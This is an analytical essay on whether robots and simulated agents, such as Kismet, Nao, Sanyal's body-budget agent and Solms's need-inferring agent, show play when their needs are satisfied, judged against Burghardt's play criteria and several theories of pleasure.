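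Kismet could hardly have done so, since it had no arms, as Time's *The Machine Nurturer* noted. In the slinky run, "Play" consisted of watching an object that someone else moved. This is not a modified version of any serious behaviour, and an observer would be more likely to say that the experimenter was playing. Breazeal did consider solitary play. Her 1998 paper gives the example of the robot playing with its own voice, but her dissertation two years later lists a drive to play alone as a possible extension.

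### What later systems added

Kismet is more than 25 years old, and the Nao experiments are ten years old. Lewis and Cañamero intended their pleasure model for Robin, a Nao "toddler" they were already developing with a more elaborate simulated body. Robin has what Cañamero and Lewis call "robot diabetes", which is meant to let children aged 7 to 12 with diabetes practise managing the disease. Toy food raises Robin's simulated blood glucose, and "insulin" lowers it.

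*Surprise! Using Physiological Stress for Allostatic Regulation Under the Active Inference Framework* (2024) describes a simulated agent that gradually loses energy and "socialness", which it can restore with food or a friend. The agent can act before a need arises as well as afterwards, so it may be busy while satiated. But preparing for hunger or loneliness is not play.

Cañamero also worked on a later robot in which play is again a need. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (Heikkinen, Silvennoinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated robot called Reachy with needs labelled thirst, hunger and curiosity. A drink relieves thirst, a cookie hunger and a teddy curiosity, and the program calls the motivation for the teddy "Play". Reachy asks for what it lacks with one of three babbling sounds, and a person must work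 out which object each sound means. In tests with 28 people, the robot and the person learned to understand each other better when Reachy made a different gesture for each satisfied need.

The new element here is that the robot learns how to ask. It responds to the teddy much as it does to the cookie, by beeping cheerfully and making a gesture. Each of its need variables starts at a set point of 0.5 and decays exponentially, with curiosity decaying fastest. If nobody gives the robot anything for eight time steps, its deficits are about 0.32 for curiosity, 0.28 for thirst and 0.24 for hunger. Curiosity remains the largest deficit however long the neglect goes on, so, oddly, a starving Reachy would still ask for the teddy first. Heikkinen and colleagues chose unequal rates to keep people's expectations from biasing the results, not to model how animals play.

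The most playful recent agents have no simulated needs. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) connected AI coding assistants to simulated bodies on a virtual island for thirty hours without giving them a task. The thirteen agents of the main type commonly climbed hills, stacked blocks and laid out pictures, although one never stepped onto a raised platform. Some invented versions of bowling and other sports. One challenged itself to hop round a ring of eight blocks without touching the ground. After their time on the island, the agents generally did better than newcomers on tests such as building a tall tower, because they had written down useful techniques. This resembles Burghardt's tertiary play, which builds new abilities.

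The prompt described these agents as curious and easily bored, which played a role somewhat like that of Kismet's numerical stimulation drive. Cloos and colleagues also ran five agents without that description to see how much it mattered. Neither group had an energy level that could run low, so testing whether such agents would play less when hungry would first require giving them a need for food.

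## Exploratory play in an agent with a simulated body budget

The coding assistants on the virtual island had no simulated needs, while Kismet and the Nao had needs but little scope for playing. In *ReCoN-Ipsundrum*, Sanyal (2026) tested exploratory play in an agent with a simulated need, called a body budget. The agent kept stopping to look around when it had the body budget, but hardly ever did without it. Sanyal's design draws on a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey, who expects conscious animals to seek out sensations for their own sake.

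### Why Humphrey expects sentient animals to play

Humphrey (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness*, suggests that sensations began as bodily reactions. A simple ancestral animal wriggled one way when salt touched it and another way in red light. Later, its brain began to keep a copy of each command to wriggle, which gave the animal a record of what was happening to it. When wriggling stopped being useful, the brain sent the command to its own map of the body instead of to the muscles. This created a feedback loop, in which activity could continue after the stimulus had gone and settle into a stable, repeating pattern. Humphrey calls this pattern an ipsundrum and believes animals experience it as sensation. He admits the story is at best partly right.

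On this theory, the benefit of sensation is a sense of self. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 311*, Humphrey says that animals are not born with a complete sense of self and have to build it through experience. He therefore expects sentient animals to look for new experiences even when these do not help them find food or avoid danger. He calls this tendency qualiaphilia and gives children's exploratory games as an example.

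Humphrey predicts which animals play, whereas surplus resource theory also predicts when they play. He thinks only mammals and birds are sentient, and he doubts reports of play in octopuses and bumblebees. The turtle with the basketball is awkward for his view because it seems to have been seeking sensation.

Humphrey could reply that some play occurs without sentience. According to *only mammals and birds are sentient*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of his book, he treats a clear lack of sensory play as strong evidence against sentience, and sensation-seeking as strong evidence for it. The summary adds that, in theory, a machine could show both sensory play and sensation-seeking without being sentient. Humphrey accepts that no single behaviour on his list of signs settles whether something is sentient.

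### Three versions of the agent

Sanyal's basic version is a small program called a Request Confirmation Network, or ReCoN, whose parts exchange requests and confirmations. Before each move, it simulates the possible actions a few steps ahead and picks the one with the highest score. It already keeps a copy of its own commands, as in the second stage of Humphrey's story, but like the other versions, it does not learn.

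The next version adds a feedback loop, so that the response to a stimulus fades gradually. In the simplest case, the share of the response that remains from one step to the next is

α = d + (1 − d) × f

where d is the share that carries over without feedback and f is the strength of the feedback. Suppose that d is 0.5 and f is 0.8. Then α is 0.9, and 59 per cent of the response is left after five steps. With the feedback switched off, α is 0.5 and only 3 per cent is left.

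The full version also has a body budget, an internal variable with a set point. Unpleasant stimuli drain the budget and pleasant ones top it up. The program uses the budget to calculate valence, which is higher the closer the budget is to its set point, and arousal, which rises with the demands on the budget and with errors in predicting it. Both numbers affect the score of each action:

score = 2.0 × valence − 1.2 × arousal − 0.8 × salience − 0.4 × |budget − set point| + other terms

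Salience is the strength of the agent's response to what it senses. The other terms include a novelty bonus and a penalty for touching hazards. The agent prefers high valence because Sanyal wrote that preference into the formula. Valence has a weight of 2.0, so an action that raises it by 0.1 gains 0.2 points.

### The play test

Sanyal ran each version for 200 steps in a grid world with neutral textures and no reward, and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. The novelty bonus was on. A scan meant at least two turns on the spot within three steps.

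| Version | Feedback loop | Body budget | Average scans in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No | About 1 |
| Loop only | Yes | No | About 1 |
| Full | Yes | Yes | 31.4 |

The full version scanned about once every six steps, while the version without the body budget scanned an average of 0.9 times in the whole run. Across 20 seeds, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the full version's average was 25.8 to 38.2 scans per run, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

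Its movements were also far from random. The entropy of its actions was 1.29, compared with 1.99 for an agent choosing at random, and it stayed in one place for less time than the random agent did. Metoyer's agents with a reset moved almost at random. The full version could also navigate well. In a separate test with a goal, hazards and no novelty bonus, it reached the goal 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the basic version and 72 per cent for the version with only the loop.

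All three versions saw a similar number of different views in the play test, between about 136 and 140. Sanyal counted a view as new if the agent faced a new direction, even if it had not moved, so an agent could add to its total by turning on the spot. Similar totals therefore do not show that the agents covered similar amounts of ground.

If Humphrey's theory applied to such a simple agent, the feedback loop should have made it more playful, but the loop on its own made no difference to scanning. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because Sanyal's loop carries a single number and the agent has no sense of self to build up. Sanyal also did not test a version with a body budget and no loop, so it is unclear whether the loop contributed to scanning when combined with a body budget.

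### Turning as investigation and as caution

The scanning may have a simpler explanation in the action score. Sanyal penalized forward movement at high arousal to make an aroused agent more cautious. Suppose a step forward normally scores 0.1 more than a turn, and the penalty is half the arousal. The agent would then walk forward when its arousal is 0.1 but turn when it is 0.3. The other two versions have no arousal, so the penalty never affects them. Sanyal did not report a play test without the penalty, which would show how much of the scanning it causes.

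Another of Sanyal's tests treats turning as a sign of caution. After the agent touches a hazard for one step, the program holds it in a safe place with the hazard gone and records the moves it would have made over the next 200 steps. Sanyal measured how long the agent took to plan five moves in a row without a turn. The full version took about 90 steps on average, and the others took 5, the minimum possible.

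Sanyal interprets this as caution that lingers after the danger has passed. But the full version also turned often in the play test, where Sanyal had not forced it to touch a hazard, and Sanyal did not run a comparison without the hazard. Some of the 90 steps may therefore reflect its usual turning.

Siviy's rats also mixed play with caution, but an observer could tell the two apart because rats wrestle when playing and not when checking for cats. Sanyal's agent makes the same movement in both tests, and only the test's name distinguishes investigation from caution.

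Even if the turning is investigation, it may be exploration rather than play. Panksepp attributed spontaneous exploration to an emotional system he called SEEKING. The article *Consciousness* supports his view that this emotion is pleasant in itself, and explains that exploring is rewarding because it helps animals learn. That explanation does not fit Sanyal's agent, which tracks where it has been to calculate the novelty bonus but does not otherwise learn.

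The scanning meets some of Burghardt's criteria better than others. It has no obvious use in a world without rewards, except perhaps in avoiding hazards, and the agent repeats it with some variation. But it is not an exaggerated or incomplete version of a serious behaviour. It is also not reinforcing in the ordinary sense, because the agent cannot learn, so having scanned cannot make it scan more often. At most, it could be what Burghardt calls primary play.

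### Choosing the scenic route

Sanyal also tested for qualiaphilia by letting the agent choose between two equally safe lanes to the same goal, a scenic one with varied features and a dull one with uniform features. Before the test, Sanyal made one or both lanes familiar, so that the novelty bonus could favour the less familiar one.

The full version's preference for the scenic lane hardly depended on which lane was familiar. It chose the scenic lane only 1 percentage point more often when the dull lane was familiar. For the other versions, the difference was 7 points, which Sanyal takes as a sign that they were following novelty. However, the confidence interval for that difference runs from −2 to 16 points, so they may not have been responding to novelty.

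The full version preferred scenery because scenery raised its score. At the fork, it predicted a valence of 0.91 and an arousal of 0.24 for the scenic lane, and 0.88 and 0.32 for the dull one. Under the formula's weights, lower arousal added 0.096 points to the scenic lane's advantage and higher valence added 0.06. The other versions could not have had this preference, because Sanyal's program replaces pleasant input with zero when there is no body budget.

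The agent seeks scenery to meet a need, since scenery tops up its budget much as food tops up the energy of a homeostatic agent. This falls short of liking sensation for its own sake. Sanyal acknowledges that the agent's preference depends on the value built into the scenery. Judging by the formula, a satiated agent should also care less about scenery than one with a low budget, because a top-up at the set point would push the budget too high.

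### Whether the agent was satiated

The play test offered no competing reward, which is one condition of a relaxed field. However, Sanyal's maps of the agents' movements also show how they avoided hazards, so the world was apparently not entirely safe. A relaxed field also requires that the agent's needs be met, and Sanyal did not test whether scanning changed when the body budget was set high or low. The result therefore shows that having a body budget increases scanning, but not whether a full budget has that effect.

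The agent might even scan more when its budget was low. If a shortfall raises arousal, it also raises the penalty for moving forward, which gives the agent more reason to turn on the spot. That would be the opposite of the pattern in calves, fawns and rats.

Sanyal does not claim that any version is conscious, and concludes that a programmer can easily produce the kind of behaviour that theories link to consciousness. Butlin and colleagues, whose approach Sanyal follows, treat such features as evidence that raises or lowers the probability of consciousness but does not settle the question. Sanyal therefore recommends inspecting how a program works and disabling parts of it, as well as watching what it does.

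Sanyal tested the feedback loop by switching off the feedback and the carry-over early in a run. This reduced the agent's later response by 20 per cent in the version with only the loop and by 28 per cent in the full version. Sanyal concedes that the test is partly circular, because the loop was included to make the response last. A similar test for play would switch off valence, arousal and the forward penalty one at a time and count the scans.

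### A later version with an energy level

In an April 2026 follow-up, *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026), the agent has an explicit energy level, which falls as it lives and moves and rises when it eats. The agent's distress is the amount by which its energy falls short of the set point, so it is zero at or above that point. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, by contrast, an overfed agent also has a drive, which it can reduce by burning off the surplus. Sanyal's agent would gain nothing from this, so a need to burn off energy could not explain its activity at a high energy level.

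Sanyal used this agent to study helping. In some runs, the agent's total distress was its own distress plus λ times a partner's distress, much as in Yoshida and Man's experiment. In the simplest task, the agent had one item of food and an energy of 0.55, and its partner's energy was 0.20. The agent ate the food when λ was below about 0.91 and passed it to the partner when λ was higher.

Even then, with λ at 0.95, passing the food scored 0.1 points lower than eating it on valence and 0.03 lower on the budget term, but 0.21 higher on arousal. The agent helped because doing so kept its arousal down, so it would be misleading to say it enjoyed being generous.

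In a longer task, the agent had to fetch food from one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other. Agents with access to the partner's energy level but with λ set to zero never helped, because nothing in the program connected that information to their score. Scrambling the information also stopped the other agents from helping. When living and moving used more energy, the agents did not help at any value of λ Sanyal tried, up to 1.

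The agents that did not help collected the food, ate it and then stood idle while their partner lost energy. Sanyal had switched off the novelty bonus for these tests, and moving used energy, so the agents had little reason to do anything else. They behaved like the agent in the worked example that rests when there is no bonus for play. The comparison with the 31 scans is only suggestive, because the two experiments also differed in their worlds and in how the agents' bodies worked.

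Sanyal varied how quickly the agents used energy, but was interested only in their helping behaviour. The play test would be easy to repeat with this agent, since an experimenter could start the agent at any energy level and compare its scanning with the novelty bonus on and off.

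## Feeling machines: Man and Damasio's proposal and Solms's agent

Sanyal gave an agent a body budget without claiming that it felt anything. Other researchers, who also start from homeostasis, hope to build machines that have feelings or something close to them. They treat a good feeling as a sign that the machine's condition or prospects are improving, which leaves it unclear what the machine could enjoy once its condition is already good.

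### Robots that can come to harm

In 2019, the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed giving robots an "artificial equivalent of feeling". SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019) reports that they complained that today's robots do not represent their internal state in a way that would let them experience it. They wanted robots that must keep themselves within a narrow range of suitable conditions, as living things do.

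A robot can look after its body only if it can sense the body's condition, and soft materials can help. Nerdist describes an electronic skin with droplets of liquid metal in a rubbery base. A tear ruptures the droplets and changes the damaged area's conductivity, so the robot can detect the tear. A robot with this skin is also easier to damage than a steel one, and Man and Damasio wanted that vulnerability.

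In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) restate the proposal as a "feeling-like device" that would motivate a machine and help it evaluate its own behaviour. They hold that in organisms with minds, feelings are the mental expression of how well the body is maintaining itself. The machine's equivalent would be a signal about its own condition that also guides its behaviour. The phrase "feeling-like" leaves open whether the machine would experience this signal.

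Man and colleagues object that earlier homeostatic systems only kept some arbitrary number, such as the Nao's simulated energy level, within a set range. They instead built a neural network whose decisions affected its own ability to learn. It had to recognise handwritten digits, and each digit could also change its learning rate, which controls how much it adjusts after each example. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the rate, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, the network simulated itself with and without the latest change, and accepted the change only if it would have made the network classify recent digits more accurately.

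This network did far better than one with a constant learning rate when the experimenters kept swapping the digits' labels, and slightly worse when the labels stayed the same. The constant-rate network fell to near chance at the highest rate of swapping. The experimenters did not compare the vulnerable network with standard methods of adjusting the learning rate, so its advantage may have come from having an adjustable rate rather than from being vulnerable.

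The network could not have played, however well it met its need, because it could only classify digits. Once its learning rate suited the conditions, there was reason to reject further changes, but the network still had to keep classifying.

### What a safe machine has left to gain

Damasio later co-wrote *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025), which comes closer to a prediction about satiation. It ties valence to changes in the agent's predicted integrity, meaning its prospects of avoiding death or irreparable breakdown. Valence is positive when these prospects improve and negative when they worsen.

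They cite simulated agents that follow the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for the variety of its future actions and situations. These agents go straight to food when their energy is low and otherwise explore in varied ways. Suppose an agent scores 2 points for each step it takes freely and none for each step it has to take along a particular route. It has enough energy for 5 steps, food is 3 steps away, and a meal would keep it alive for 100 more. Wandering until it dies would score 10 points, while walking straight to the food would score nothing for 3 steps and then up to 200.

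The formula contains no pleasure and no bonus for play, yet it produces part of the relaxed-field pattern because hunger suppresses free movement. But varied movement alone is not play, since Metoyer's agents with a reset also moved variably.

Christov-Moore and colleagues focus on a related quantity called empowerment, which measures how much influence an agent's actions have over what happens next. A well-fed agent that wanted more influence would have a reason to practise new skills, and this practice resembles Burghardt's tertiary play. Their account of valence would also allow the practice to feel good, since a new skill can improve the prospects of an agent that is already safe. But on their account, play that taught the agent nothing and left its prospects unchanged should feel neutral.

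### An agent that has to infer its own needs

The neuropsychologist Mark Solms leads a team at the University of Cape Town that is trying to build an artificial agent with feelings. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must meet three competing needs to survive in a simulated world.

In an earlier version, which Solms describes in Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion*, the needs were to breathe, to find energy and to rest. The agent had to keep breathing on its way to distant energy supplies. It damaged itself by bumping into things, and it could not look for energy while it rested to repair the damage. PRISM's *Mark Solms* (2025), a podcast interview, adds that the agent's resources move with four "seasons" and it can climb a hill to find out which season it is.

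The agent cannot look up how hungry or damaged it is. It works roughly as follows.

1. Separate programs simulate the agent's body and surroundings. They keep the true values to themselves and send the agent a limited set of readings.
2. From these readings and its past experience, the agent infers the state of its needs and its opportunities to meet them.
3. It gives priority to the need whose pursuit would most increase its confidence that it will survive.
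4. It chooses a plan for meeting that need, compares the results with what it expected, and adjusts its confidence in the plan. Meanwhile, it deals with its other needs by fixed routines.
5. It keeps reconsidering which need should come first.

The agent makes these choices by active inference, a method in which it favours plans with low "expected free energy". Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, divide this quantity into two parts:

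expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the gap between the results the agent expects from a plan and the results it prefers. Ambiguity is how poorly the agent's readings would reveal the true situation. The agent may therefore do better to climb the hill before looking for food, even though the climb does not feed it.

The words "sentient" and "play" can mislead in this field. Friston and colleagues call behaviour "sentient" if the agent plans by predicting what it will sense as a result of its actions, and they leave open whether the agent experiences anything. They also discuss nerve cells in a dish that learned to "play" the video game Pong. When the cells missed the ball, the experimenters gave them unpredictable stimulation, which, according to the theory, such networks act to avoid. This is very different from play in a relaxed field.

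### The argument that such an agent feels

The main example in *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021) is a person trying to escape from a room full of carbon dioxide. Breathing is normally automatic, but the person has no reflex for choosing which way to go. The feeling of suffocation gets worse or better as they move, so they can tell whether they are going the right way. According to this theory, feelings evolved to guide choices when an organism has no ready-made response.

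Solms and colleagues argue that the states guiding such choices have three features. First, they are good or bad for the organism itself. A lack of oxygen is bad for someone in a burning building but not for the universe. Second, they differ in kind, so they cannot be added together. Overheating at 8 out of 10 and suffocation at 8 out of 10 do not make a "total need" of 16 out of 20, and an animal that combined them this way might escape the flames but suffocate. Third, they are selective, because an organism feels only the needs that it has prioritised and is unsure of meeting.

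The second feature is a criticism of agents like Keramati and Gutkin's, which combine all their deviations into one drive. Solms and colleagues accept that their own agent must also reduce its options to a single number to choose, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. They say the agent calculates this number from a model that keeps the needs separate.

They conclude that a state with all three features is a feeling, and that an agent with such states feels. The argument depends on the agent's limited access to its own body. They think that an agent that could read its true condition directly would have no point of view of its own, because its view of that condition could never differ from the facts.

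Critics of functionalism about feeling could accept every step of this description and still reject the conclusion. Solms points out that damage to two cubic millimetres of the upper brainstem can abolish consciousness, and that rats without a cortex still groom, mate and play. This evidence supports the view that feeling and play depend on old, deep parts of the mammalian brain, but it does not show that a program with the same functions would feel anything.

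### Returning to a useless place

At a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, researchers on animal and artificial consciousness held a straw poll on which single test gives the most compelling evidence that a non-human is conscious. Hedonic place preference won. In this test, an experimenter gives an animal a drug such as cocaine or morphine in one part of its enclosure and then sees whether it spends more time there. Zebrafish spend more time where they received the drug. Food would have the same effect, but an animal might follow food by instinct. The drugs do not nourish the fish, so many researchers infer that the fish return because the drugs feel good.

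Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass a version of this test, but do not report running it. The experimenter would present signals that had reliably led the agent to something it needed, such as energy, in a place that no longer supplied it. The agent would infer that it could meet the need there, prioritize that need, and keep going back. The need would grow until it outweighed the misleading signals, and the agent would leave.

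They also say that passing would settle nothing by itself. A simple machine with a faulty sensor that recorded cocaine as food would also keep returning to the cocaine until it ran out of fuel, without any uncertainty or experience. They care about how the agent produces the behaviour. They suggest dropping the trick, because an agent pushed away from its preferred state that has to infer its condition would already be as good a candidate for feeling.

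This is a change of emphasis from the PRISM interview a year earlier, in which Solms hoped that researchers would agree on a set of tests in advance and expected the agent to pass some of the main ones within three to five years. The 2026 paper still asks for agreement in advance but warns that this test may be an experimental dead end. If the argument rests entirely on the mechanism, a sceptic who rejects that argument has no reason to be impressed by the test result.

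The test is also weaker evidence about pleasure at satiation than it might seem. Solms and colleagues mention that people eat chocolate for its taste when they have no shortage of sugar. Their agent would return to the useless place because it had wrongly inferred that it was meeting a need, but a person can enjoy chocolate after a large dinner without making that mistake.

An agent that infers its needs may infer that it is hungry when its energy is full, or that it is satiated when its energy is low. "Satiated" can therefore describe either its actual energy or its inferred need. An experimenter can read both values, so if the agent visited the useless place with a full energy supply, the experimenter could check whether it had inferred a need before describing the visit as enjoyment for its own sake.

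### Why a satisfied agent has little to feel

Solms holds that an organism feels pleasure as it moves towards its set point and displeasure as it moves away. A fall in its energy deficit from 50 to 40 should therefore feel good, but a deficit that stays at zero should give no pleasure, because nothing is improving. The selective part of the theory supports this conclusion, because an agent that is sure of meeting its needs can leave them to its routines and feel none of them.

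This fits a hungry person's pleasure in the first mouthfuls of dinner better than it fits play, because an animal in a relaxed field has no urgent deficit to reduce.

The theory does offer one source of pleasure when every need is met, because Solms also describes pleasure as falling uncertainty. A well-fed agent that climbs the hill and learns where next season's food will be becomes more confident of surviving, although its energy deficit has not changed. By this description the climb should feel good, but it would fail Burghardt's first criterion for play because it is still a search for food.

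The other solution is to make play a need. Panksepp counted PLAY among the basic emotional systems of the mammalian brain, as does *The 'Id' knows more than the 'ego' admits*, which he wrote with Solms. The notes to The Innovation Show's *Mark Solms The Hidden Spring Part 5 Feelings 2*, an interview about Solms's book, list seeking and play under "emotional needs". In his précis, Solms calls emotional needs "no less homeostatic" than bodily ones. His three examples are fleeing, which corrects a signal of danger; attacking, which corrects frustration; and crying and searching, which correct separation.

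None of these examples shows what playing would correct. The obvious candidate is a shortage of play, which is supported by the rebound in play that Panksepp and Beatty found in rats after isolation. An agent with this need would work much like Kismet with its built-in need for stimulation. Play would feel good while the shortage was shrinking and stop feeling good once the agent had played enough. On Solms's theory, meeting the need would also have to involve some uncertainty. A robot that could always meet it by tapping the same ball might do so by routine and feel nothing. Needing a willing partner would add uncertainty, because the robot could never be quite sure of getting a game.

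The three needs that Solms listed for the earlier agent do not include play. In the same conversation on the Thoughtforms Life Podcast, he called play "a wonderful emotional drive" that all mammals, and possibly birds, share. But he also called it "relatively arbitrary", like attachment, because it depends on what kind of creature one is, and he said he was looking for something more fundamental than mammalian values. That is a reasonable way to choose needs for a simple agent, but an agent with only those needs would be a poor place to look for the pleasure of play, even if Solms is right about everything else.

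Panksepp describes pleasure slightly differently. In *The basic emotional circuits of mammalian brains*, Panksepp (2011) writes that positive affects mark "comfort zones" that support survival. An animal can stay in a comfort zone, so it seems it could go on feeling good without first recovering from something. He also lists emotional feelings separately from homeostatic ones such as hunger, whereas Solms treats both as forms of homeostasis. An engineer who followed Panksepp might therefore give a robot a play system that becomes active in safe conditions, with no play level to replenish.

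### Pleasure in learning faster than expected

Active inference has its own version of the puzzle about satiation. An agent that tries to avoid surprise would seem to do best by finding a dark, empty room and staying there. The usual answer is that living creatures expect to be warm and fed, so the hunger they soon feel in such a room counts as surprise. But this answer depends on hunger, and if the room had heating and a full refrigerator, the agent would seem to have no reason to leave.

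Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, accept the usual answer but think it leaves play and curiosity unexplained. They also discuss Friston's later work, in which agents explore to reduce uncertainty about the future. In their view, this explains why an agent would explore but not why exploring should feel good.

They propose that an agent feels good when it reduces its prediction error faster than it expected to. Prediction error is the difference between what an agent predicts and what it then senses. Say an agent expects its error to fall by 5 points a minute. If the error falls from 40 to 30 in a minute, the agent should feel good. If it falls only from 40 to 38, the agent should feel frustrated. A theory on which any reduction in error is pleasant would predict that the agent enjoys both minutes.

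An agent that feels this way should look for surprises it can learn to handle. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of a concert, where the music is boring if it is so familiar that the listener has nothing left to learn, or too complex to follow. Between these extremes, the listener can make progress. An agent may even do well to create extra error for itself, because it can then enjoy reducing it. This could explain the hopping challenge that one of the agents on the virtual island set itself, although nobody has shown that the agent enjoyed it.

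Hunger would interrupt this kind of play. The agent's overall feeling depends on how well it is reducing error as a whole, including errors about its body. Kiverstein and colleagues note that when an agent neglects a pressing need, its overall progress slows, and the resulting bad feeling can prompt it to change its priorities. A hungry agent can also reduce error rapidly by eating. Once it is full, eating reduces little further error, and the agent can make more progress by working on a manageable puzzle.

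Their argument is philosophical, and they did not build an agent to test it. They cite findings that infants look longest at things of medium complexity, and that rats prefer parts of a maze slightly more complex than those they are used to. These findings support the claim about what animals seek out, but do not show that the animals enjoy such complexity or seek it more when they are well fed.

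Roboticists had already built machines that work on a similar principle. In the Playground Experiment, which *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes, a four-legged robot sat on an infant's play mat with some objects and a second robot. Its reward was learning progress, meaning the fall in its prediction errors. Suppose over some period its error stays at 0.1 for a familiar toy, falls from 0.6 to 0.45 for a new one, and stays at 0.9 for a toy that behaves at random. The robot earns a reward of 0.15 for the new toy and nothing for the other two. It will therefore move on once it has mastered the new toy, and unlike some agents rewarded for surprise, it will not get stuck in front of a television with random channels.

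The robot discovered what it could do with the objects and then how to interact vocally with the other robot. *Tracking Emotions* (2020) applies the same idea to choosing goals. Its program monitors the error for each goal and for the whole system, and favours goals whose errors are falling steeply. In both cases, the programmers could calculate learning progress without assuming that the machine felt it. Learning progress is also a bonus they added to the reward, like the 10 points for play in the earlier worked example, but it has the advantage of running out when there is nothing left to learn.

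### What each account predicts at satiation

The accounts lead to different expectations for an agent that has met all its bodily needs and is in no danger.

| Account | What feels good | What the satiated agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Christov-Moore and colleagues | Better prospects of staying intact | Explore, and gain skills that may help later |
| Solms, with bodily needs only | Returning to a set point, or becoming surer of doing so | Rest, or find out about future supplies |
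| Solms, with play as a need | Making up a shortage of play | Play until the shortage is gone |
| Kiverstein and colleagues | Reducing error faster than expected | Look for surprises it can learn to handle |

The entries are mostly inferences from the theories, since none of these researchers reports testing a satiated agent that was free to play. The first and last accounts both predict activity that teaches the agent something, so neither easily explains entirely useless play.

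Testing the agent with a ball it has completely mastered would help to separate the last two accounts. An agent with a need for play should return to the ball after a day without it, while an agent that enjoys only unexpected progress should ignore the ball, however long the break. The turtle that banged its basketball around for years looks more like the agent that needs play, but the turtle could still have been learning, because a floating ball may never become fully predictable to it.

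## Do any of these agents play, and how could one find out?

None of the artificial agents clearly meets all five of Burghardt's criteria for play. The most direct test would be to set an agent's needs to several levels and score how much it plays at each, but nobody appears to have done this.

### The six cases compared

The numbers in the table refer to Burghardt's criteria: the behaviour is (1) not fully functional, (2) spontaneous or rewarding, (3) different from the serious version, (4) repeated but not rigid, and (5) started in a relaxed field. Nearly any program that acts without a prompt is "spontaneous", so criterion 2 is treated as met here only if the activity earned the agent a reward.

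| Agent | Needs that vary | Behaviour compared at different levels of need? | Criteria met | Origin of the play-like activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated foragers | Energy | Only above and below a threshold built into the rules | 1 and 5 | Programmed, with an evolved rate of play |
| Key-grabbing grid agents | Exploring, grasping, opening | No, every episode began at the same level | 1 to 3, perhaps 4, not 5 | Learned |
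| Nao | Hunger, thirst | No, both needs were rarely if ever met at once | None | No play-like activity |
| Kismet | Company, stimulation, rest | In one demonstration, as its need for stimulation rose and fell | None clearly | Programmed |
| Scanning agent with a body budget | Body budget | No | 1, perhaps 4 | Programmed |
| Agent that infers its needs | Three survival needs | No | Not tested | No play-like activity reported |

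The simulated foragers play in a relaxed field only because the rules require it, and their play has no movements to examine. Auerbach and colleagues concede that calling it play may look like "a sleight of hand". In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the agents with the most play-like activity had pressing needs, while those with low needs moved almost at random.

Lewis and Cañamero logged the Nao's deficits and active behaviours throughout every run, so they could look up what it did when it was least hungry and thirsty. They would learn little about play from this, because the robot had nothing to interact with except food and drink.

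*A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024) comes closest to testing satiation. It compares simulated foragers that could sense how full they were with others that could not. The agents that could sense fullness spent more than twice as much time standing still. They often waited in front of food before eating it and wasted much less of it, so standing still was useful to them. But the study did not compare the same agent when hungry and when full, and it did not measure play.

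### Four reasons for a satiated agent to be active

An agent whose needs are met could be active because it is burning off surplus energy, collecting a novelty bonus, meeting a need to play or practising a skill. It could have several of these reasons at once. Yoshida and colleagues, for example, regard curiosity rewards as compatible with homeostatic ones.

An agent that is only burning off a surplus should rest once it reaches its set point. Until then, it should have no preference among activities that use the same energy, whether they involve familiar objects or new ones. A day without toys should not change its later behavior, provided the experimenter keeps its energy constant that day. It should also stay active near the end of its life, because burning energy earns an immediate reward.

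An agent with a novelty bonus should play whenever it can't earn a larger reward by meeting a need. It should lose interest in a toy as the toy becomes familiar, and start playing again when the experimenter brings a new one. A day without toys should affect how much it plays only if familiar things become novel again with time. Near the end of its life, the agent should play as much as ever. If it is hungry, it might play more, because once it has too few steps left to reach food, it gains little by looking for it.

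An agent with a need to play should play more after a day without toys, even if the only toy available is an old one. Once it has played enough, it should stop, even if the experimenter offers it a new toy. Being overfed should affect the reward for refilling the play reserve just as hunger does, making no difference with squared distances but lowering the reward with straight-line distance. This agent, too, has no reason to stop playing near the end of its life.

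Practice can help an agent later even when it achieves nothing at the time. *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, by Barto, Singh and Lewis, shows this with a simulated agent in a small grid with two boxes. In one version of the experiment, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, and the boxes contained food only in the second half of its life. Barto and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions to see which led the agent to eat the most. The best one gave the agent −0.01 when it was hungry and a box was half open, and −0.05 whenever else it was hungry. A hungry agent therefore got 0.04 more reward for opening a box, even an empty one. The agent learned how to get to the boxes while they were empty, so it could start eating as soon as food appeared.

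Barto and colleagues call this early activity "play", in quotation marks. But their agent counted as hungry at every step except the one after a meal, so it did all its early playing while hungry. The experiment supports the idea that practice can be worth rewarding, but it is not evidence that agents practise when satiated.

An agent that plans its practice should stop when it has too little time left to use the skill. *Selection for Optimal Age-Dependent Schedules of Play Behavior* (1977) similarly predicts that younger animals will devote more time and energy to play than older ones. In one of Mallpress and Špinka's models, where play improves an animal's ability to escape predators, play makes up at least 5 per cent of the animal's choices only if the modelled life lasts at least 175 steps. (This may not be entirely because a short life leaves less time to use the skill. It also leaves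 less time to collect the energy needed to reproduce.)

This prediction about the end of life has two exceptions. If the skill is useful only at the very end, practice should continue until then, as it does in the version of Mallpress and Špinka's model where only play teaches the animal to reproduce successfully. The second exception is an agent like the one with the boxes, which is rewarded for opening a box, not for using what it has learned. Unless its reward changed with age, it would have the same incentive to open boxes on its last day as on its first. Its behaviour could then look just like that of an agent with a permanent bonus for opening boxes, even though its reward exists because practice is useful.

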